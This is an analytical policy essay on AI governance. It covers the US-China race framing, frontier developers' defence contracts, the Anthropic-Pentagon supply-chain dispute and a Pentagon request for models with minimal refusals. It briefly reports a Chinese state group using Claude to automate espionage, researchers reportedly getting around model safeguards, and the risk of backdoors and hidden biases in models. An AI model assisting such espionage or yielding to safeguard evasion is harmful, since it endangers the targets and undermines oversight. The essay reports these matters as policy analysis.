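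Perceived horror hardly distinguishes the restraints that lasted from those that ended. Of the nine restraints that score high on it, four held and five ended. It may still matter at the start, because public alarm about fallout, mines and blindness helped produce several of these limits. It seems a much weaker reason to keep them when officials think their country is in danger.

A clear line is not enough either, since four of the eight restraints that had one have ended. The submarine rules suggest that a line armed forces cannot follow in practice is likely to fail, but they are the only such case in the table.

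Whether others can see a breach affects how a restraint ends more than whether it ends. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban in secret because it could hide the work. Lithuania and Finland, whose new minefields would be hard to hide in the long run, left the landmine ban openly. An open withdrawal at least gives other countries time to react.

Agreements with fewer parties fared worse, the opposite of what Scharre and Lamberth expect. All three treaties between Washington and Moscow are gone, while the limits on gas and lasers, which involved more countries, held. Two governments can reach an agreement more easily, but the state that later worries them most may not be part of it. Scharre and Lamberth themselves describe the ABM and INF treaties as having collapsed once more than two powers mattered. Both treaties had by then lasted about thirty years, so having only two parties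 may well have helped while the superpowers were the only powers that mattered.

### What thirteen cases cannot prove

These scores rely on hindsight, which is a serious weakness for military value, the factor that seems to matter most. The testing halt gets a medium score on that factor because American laboratories say they do not need tests. Someone who believes that Russia and China are testing in secret might score it higher, and the case would then count against the pattern.

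Ratings of a restraint's success also depend on when they are made. In 2022, CNAS rated the landmine ban "generally successful" but warned that Russia's neighbours might reconsider it. Within three years, five of them had decided to withdraw from the treaty. CNAS also counts Japan's supposed 250 years without firearms among the most successful restrictions ever.

The thirteen cases are also not independent of each other. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia were the only parties to three of them, and the war in Ukraine contributed both to the end of New START and to five countries' withdrawal from the landmine treaty. Some restraints have also been tested more severely than others. The restraint on gas survived a world war, and the American renunciation of biological weapons survived strong evidence of Soviet cheating, but no army has yet had much reason to want a blinding laser.

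Even if every score were correct, thirteen cases would be too few to separate the effects of the five factors. With three possible scores each, the factors can combine in 243 ways, and the cases cover at most thirteen of them. In particular, the table has no restraint on a highly valued weapon that also had a clear line, quick and reliable detection, and every important rival inside the agreement, so nobody can tell from this record whether such a restraint would last.

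## How AI came to be treated as a US–China security contest

States have rarely kept restraints on weapons their officials valued highly, so the prospects for slowing AI depend heavily on how much military value officials expect from it. American officials' expectations rose steeply between 2021 and 2025. Over the same years, they wrote less and less about cooperating with China, the only other country close to the forefront of AI.

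### From competition to dominance

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with 15 members from technology, business, universities and the security services. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's final report in 2021, Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, which they already considered an equal in many areas. They feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts.

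But the commission also wanted to keep working with China. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* advised against cutting research and trade ties wholesale. It proposed "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors and called for regular high-level talks with Beijing on emerging technologies. A government following this advice could have competed hard and still negotiated limits.

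Until September 2022, the United States used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. That month, the Biden administration replaced that aim with a more demanding one for advanced chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and the machines that make chips. By default, it would refuse licences for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that made processors at 16 nanometres or below, a measure of how finely a chip is built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justifies the rules by citing China's use of such chips for weapons of mass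 destruction, military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance. At a briefing the following week, officials linked the rules to Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

Restraint became harder when the aim changed from staying two generations ahead to gaining the largest possible lead. A government with the first aim can stop once it is two generations ahead, and can even slow down if its rival does. Seeking the largest possible lead has no stopping point, and it gives the rival no reason to expect the controls to end.

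In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length series of essays predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, could arrive by 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the military advantage from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to the advantage American-led forces had in the 1991 Gulf War. Their technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and they lost 292 dead while killing between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. He also thought the leader might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike.

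Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout would be too easy. In the repeated game described earlier, this is the case where a cheater keeps so large a lead after detection that no punishment can deter it. If his forecast is right, his pessimism about treaties mostly follows. He still thought the leading country might have to delay by six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and he wanted the United States to have a lead of two years, rather than two months, so that it could delay on its own without losing its lead. He also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, so the race he described was partly a prediction. Lawfare, a national security publication, pointed out that he was raising an investment fund on the same thesis.

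Five months later the idea reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises lawmakers on relations with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) with the approval of all 12 members. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give AI and data centre companies multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would assign their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. However, the report introduces AI as one of several industries that Beijing wanted to dominate, alongside chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. That describes an industrial policy and is weak evidence that China had an AGI project to race against.

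The Trump administration made the race official policy in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. Trump's preamble, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025), calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The plan relies heavily on removing regulations, though it also includes sections on tighter chip controls, biosecurity and government testing of the most capable models for security risks.

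Some China hawks found the plan too soft. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, a defence researcher, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, complain that the plan mentions China only twice and ignores Beijing's political aims. They make the same criticism of the 2025 National Security Strategy, which they say treated China mainly as an economic challenge. By then "winning" could mean military superiority, market share or setting the world's technical standards, and a policy that served one of these aims could damage another.

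### Chinese plans and Chinese spending

China announced its own AI ambitions before any of these American documents appeared. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must take the high ground in the core technologies. At another Politburo session in April 2025, he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The official headline on that session included the instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications". The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

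Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks China's leaders see AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Xi's military metaphors and a *People's Daily* article in which a computer scientist called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. The language supports this reading, but the orders that came with it were about chips, software and industrial use. Abiri also concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and rule changes.

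Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. The investment figures exclude Chinese state funds, but even if state money had tripled the Chinese total, it would have been only about a quarter of the American one.

Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described it as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The evidence cannot rule out a secret state programme, but it suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants applications and independence from American chips, and that several companies want AGI but have far less computing power than their American rivals.

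China's present position in AI may matter more for a slowdown than its goals. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies would probably catch up, even if they only wanted to sell useful products. Whether they would then pull ahead is less certain, because catching up is easier than leading. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its 2025 model on the outputs of Western models, a shortcut that would no longer be available if Western models were not ahead.

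### Would Beijing exploit an agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international rules on AI because it expects to break them. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They add that because China is behind, it gains from rules that slow everyone down. They regard Beijing's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules and speed up the spread of technology to China.

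The difference in legal systems is real, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a good precedent for this fear. But Moscow did destroy the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which let American inspectors check compliance, so a government's willingness to cheat probably depends partly on its chances of getting caught. Dodge and Hochberg's direct evidence of Chinese bad faith comes largely from trade agreements. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which succeeded against roughly four. The campaign is evidence of hostile intent, but it did not break any arms control agreement.

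Their other main argument is that AI can't be counted under a treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled people needed to build it.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is hard to reconcile with their policy. They say computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but they also want Washington to track and control chips closely enough to keep them from China. If officials can do that, they could presumably count at least some of the same chips under an agreement. The two could reply that present controls leak badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to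 such chips through foreign cloud services. But such leaks weaken the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer as well as a treaty.

### How far talk makes the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. Like an actual race, such talk can lead developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the real danger for each country was that belief in a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and questioned whether China was racing for AGI.

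The mechanism is again the security dilemma. American officials describe AI as decisive and restrict China's access to chips, Chinese officials respond by demanding self-reliance, and American officials take that response as proof of a race. Some of this has happened. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. Xi's 2025 call to master chips also made more sense after three years of American controls.

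But American rhetoric cannot have created the whole rivalry. China's 2017 AI plan came five years before the chip controls, and China's armed forces would want AI whatever American officials said. A rival's programme can have its own causes, as the Soviet hydrogen bomb did. Critics who blame the rhetoric for the rivalry have their strongest case on superintelligence. The idea of a race for it spread from American essays to an American commission without much evidence of a matching Chinese effort.

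### Selling chips to a rival

The Trump administration's willingness to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China suggests that American leaders do not believe a few months' lead in AI would decide the balance of power. In the spring of 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and the company expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter. That summer the administration reversed the decision, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

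In May 2025 the Commerce Department had also dropped a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Defenders of chip sales say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument fits the Action Plan's claim that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, but it conflicts with Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

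China has not acted as if it were in an all-out race. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell them. Beijing may have wanted to protect its own chip industry for a longer contest, but a government that expected superintelligence within two years would have had good reason to take every chip it could get.

It is also unclear how much the controls have slowed China. DeepSeek trained a competitive model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules, and reported a training cost of about $6 million, though the full development cost was probably much higher. Abiri thinks the restrictions forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. That may be true, but DeepSeek might have done even better with unrestricted chips.

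### The regulation sacrifice

Abiri mainly examines how the race framing affects domestic law. He uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win and can restore them once it is safely ahead. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers appreciably, and the security gained by winning outweighs the dangers of careless development.

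He disputes the first assumption by pointing to the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. He adds that the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, which makes it cheaper for rivals to catch up. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. China's experience partly supports him. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments, filings with the regulator and strict content controls. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while working under these rules.

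Abiri's evidence is weaker against someone who shares Aschenbrenner's forecast, because a lead of a few months would be decisive. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by scrapping its safety rules, but it also loses its lead quickly if it pauses development. He therefore makes a good case for rules that delay developers by a few weeks, and a much weaker one for a long pause by the United States alone.

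AI companies used China to argue against both a pause in development and state laws. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most capable models.

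In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the idea in the Senate, said the US should win by out-innovating China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Even so, the Republican-controlled Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

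### Laws passed despite the race

States passed their own AI safety laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

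These laws show that the race framing does not make regulation impossible, though it may still discourage limits on AI development. The laws mostly require developers to disclose and check what they are doing. None caps a developer's computing power or pace of development. Fear of China is one likely reason, but industry lobbying and doubts about how to write such a cap would also help explain the lack of limits.

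The November 2026 elections weakened the framing further. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates from both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Warnings about China do not address these concerns. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few races, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Any such legislation would still need Trump's signature.

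National security can also be a reason to restrict an American company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, reportedly after researchers at Amazon got around the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg found the department's letter so vague that they could not tell whether it covered the models themselves or only their use. In response, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release, and by November it was offering a newer Fable model to the public. Though brief, the withdrawal kept a leading American model off the market, which none of the state laws had done.

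## How frontier AI developers became part of US defense after 2024

At the start of 2024, the leading American AI developers still had rules that, at least on paper, barred the use of their models in warfare. Two years later, most of them had Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic was about to go to court over the last two limits it wanted to keep. These frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models, would have to carry out any slowdown, so their ties to the armed forces affect whether one could begin and how long it would last.

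### From bans to contracts

OpenAI moved first, removing an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on 10 January 2024. The new version still prohibited users from developing weapons or harming people. The news site The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work, and it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cybersecurity tools.

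On 4 November 2024 Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. Llama's terms had banned military use, but anyone could download the models, so Meta had little power to enforce the ban. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model.

The same week, Anthropic announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use its Claude models through Palantir, a data analysis company with a large military business, and Amazon's cloud service. On 4 December, OpenAI and Anduril, a company that makes drones and other weapons, said they would work together on defending against drone attacks. OpenAI's ban on military use had still been in place less than eleven months earlier.

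Google's pledge was older and better known. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, publicly justified the change by citing global competition and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google also had a commercial reason, since its rivals were already selling to the Pentagon.

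These were rules the companies had made for themselves, not restraint by a state, and the companies could drop them by editing a web page.

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and by mid-July it had signed agreements worth up to the same amount with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the companies' task as developing prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and within about two months the Pentagon had announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI.

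### A request for fewer refusals

Developers train their models to decline some requests, which can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A soldier asking about explosives could easily be refused too.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The request appears in an expanded version of the 2025 agreement. In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number.

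OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the clause. Its spokesman said that the file was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the file as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

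The request is well documented, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the clause ever took effect. Much of the text is blacked out, so readers cannot tell which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. The Pentagon may only have wanted a model that answers ordinary military questions, but training a model to refuse less could also make it more willing to help with an unlawful order.

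### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic was already well established in the Pentagon by then. The fullest account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

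In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons mainly on technical grounds, writing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. It also objected on principle, because it thought dropping these limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and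 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other companies had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If they meant that, his objection is strong, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval. But Anthropic was offering a way to relax its limits, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operations.

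Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon in February that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

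The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But "any lawful use" would still have allowed some of what Anthropic wanted to exclude, because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning autonomous weapons, and American agencies can buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

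### Two designations

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The narrower law covers the military's national security systems, and the other, from 2018, applies to purchasing across the federal government. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations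 in separate courts.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one.

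| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| **Could Anthropic interfere?** | No. It cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. | Yes. It shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. |
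| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| **Notice** | Anthropic had a right to respond first. | Anthropic responded later and lost, so any error was harmless. |

The two courts applied different definitions of risk, so both could be right about the law. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin pointed to Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and to the Pentagon's continued negotiations. On 4 March, two days after Michael signed a memorandum calling the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court thought the refusal of the contract term was enough to explain the Pentagon's action. Michael gave both reasons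 in his memorandum, writing that Anthropic's terms had raised the risk and that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised it further. A mixed motive fits this evidence better than either court's account.

Lin also found it inconsistent to call a company a danger after threatening to treat it as essential. But the two positions can be consistent, because an army's dependence on a product can be the reason it worries about a supplier it cannot control.

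The courts' findings on interference are compatible, because Lin was describing the model the Pentagon already had and the appeals court was describing its successor. But every developer trains new versions, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic differed in openly insisting on two limits. The majority thought that was enough, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

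Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar criticism, although CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

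Joel Thayer, whose policy institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Armed forces need to know in advance what their equipment will do, but that is a reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon was free to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawsuits were about the penalties that went beyond switching suppliers.

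On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request a week later (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably take up the case, based on only three reversals since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No later ruling was reported, so at the start of December Anthropic was still excluded under one law, though cleared under the other.

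### Replacing a supplier that refuses

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI for classified work. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems a few days earlier, according to Axios. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater", but he was judging a competitor that had just won the business.

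Anthropic was trying to limit how customers used its models, not how quickly it built them, but a developer that slowed down alone would probably face similar pressure. The Pentagon would turn to a competitor and help it move ahead with money and data. A rule that bound every American developer would avoid this problem, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

The quality of the alternatives also limits the government's ability to replace a developer. On 7 April 2026, about a month after the designations, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software, having already briefed senior officials. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking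 and signals intelligence service, was starting to use the model. In early September Michael still insisted that Anthropic was a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). A developer with a clear lead can apparently refuse some demands and keep part of the government as a customer, but slowing down would shrink its lead and remove that protection.

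### Dependence and money

The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying the model during the transition, while calling the company a threat. This suggests that some units could not stop using Claude at short notice. But large organisations often need months to replace software, and the rulings do not establish how much military work relied on Claude.

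The Pentagon would have more reason to oppose a slowdown if it expected better models than if it only depended on today's. A trained model does not change on its own, so the armed forces could keep using it while developers paused work on the next one. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit assumed that the Pentagon would want better models, writing that it could not use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". If officers plan operations and budgets around the next two or three versions, a pause would deprive them of models they were counting on. This is an inference about how the Pentagon would behave, and no public document shows it opposing a slowdown for this reason.

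The contracts are small. An award of up to $200 million over two years is worth at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the award would add about 0.5 per cent. OpenAI would be unlikely to keep racing for that sum if it otherwise wanted to stop.

The Pentagon has much more influence through other companies. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because many of its commercial customers also work for the military. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that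 companies may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. This matters for a slowdown because developers know more than anyone about the dangers of their unreleased models, and the public may hear less about those dangers if developers fear losing customers when they criticise the government.

### A constituency against slowing down

Developers and the armed forces could form a lobby against a slowdown, as weapons scientists and generals did against the test moratorium of 1958. Some personal links between them already exist. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Meta's chief technology officer, OpenAI's chief product officer, and one each from Palantir and an AI start-up.

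AI developers would probably be a more powerful lobby than the weapons laboratories were. The Livermore laboratory's only customer was the government. OpenAI has more than a billion users, large investors and its own lobbyists, and it would have commercial reasons to oppose a long pause even without military contracts. Defence work gives AI companies a better argument against limits on training runs, because they can now tell Congress that soldiers need the resulting models.

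But the people involved do not all want the same thing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The 1958 lobby failed to persuade Eisenhower to resume testing. The new links make it easier for developers and officers to resist a slowdown together, but nobody has yet proposed a slowdown that would test whether they would do so.

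### Early access to new capabilities

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards meant to resist quantum computers, and both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

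On 2 December the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The disclosure gives American officials direct evidence of the military value of unreleased models. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so early knowledge of a weakness could help it do both. There is no public evidence that it has used this weakness against anyone. But officials who have received one such warning will want the next, and they will worry about what a Chinese laboratory might find first. Officials considering a pause in AI would have a recent example of what a new model can add, whereas Truman's advisers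 had to guess what a new weapon would add when they debated the hydrogen bomb.

China's government knows that two American companies may be able to weaken encryption that Chinese networks also use, and that they told Washington before anyone else. Beijing would therefore have reason to treat American developers as part of the American security services, whatever the companies intend, and to want equally capable models of its own. Such a reaction would be typical of a security dilemma, but it is too early to say whether it has happened.

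Early access can also support restraint. Both developers held back their methods, and the warning gave defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Without a channel to the government, the companies would have had to either publish the discovery or keep it to themselves. They could also use such a channel to warn officials that a model was too dangerous to train further, though this would help only if the officials were willing to act on the warning.

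### Officials who see the risks

The White House has started to build a more regular channel for reviewing AI models before release. Techdirt, citing Axios, describes a framework under which developers can submit new models up to 30 days before release. Officials test the models' cyber capabilities against a classified standard and share the models with federal agencies and trusted companies. Participation is voluntary, and the government has not published its criteria or said which models the framework covers. Officials therefore get up to a month to prepare for a dangerous model and to start using it themselves before it is released. The description does not mention any power to block a release.

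Close contact could make officials more cautious. In his memorandum against Anthropic, Michael warned that models are vulnerable to manipulation, can contain hidden biases or backdoors, and work in ways nobody can fully see. AI safety researchers have the same worries about every developer's models. An army has particular reason to care because an unreliable model could get its own soldiers killed. If the Pentagon took these warnings seriously for all its suppliers, it could demand better testing than any regulator has and withhold contracts until they complied.

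So far the Pentagon has used these warnings mainly against Anthropic. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism", and the Pentagon's only remedy against Anthropic was to find another supplier. In June 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models on security grounds, but that order governed who could use them. Officials have shown much more interest in controlling access to powerful models than in slowing their development.

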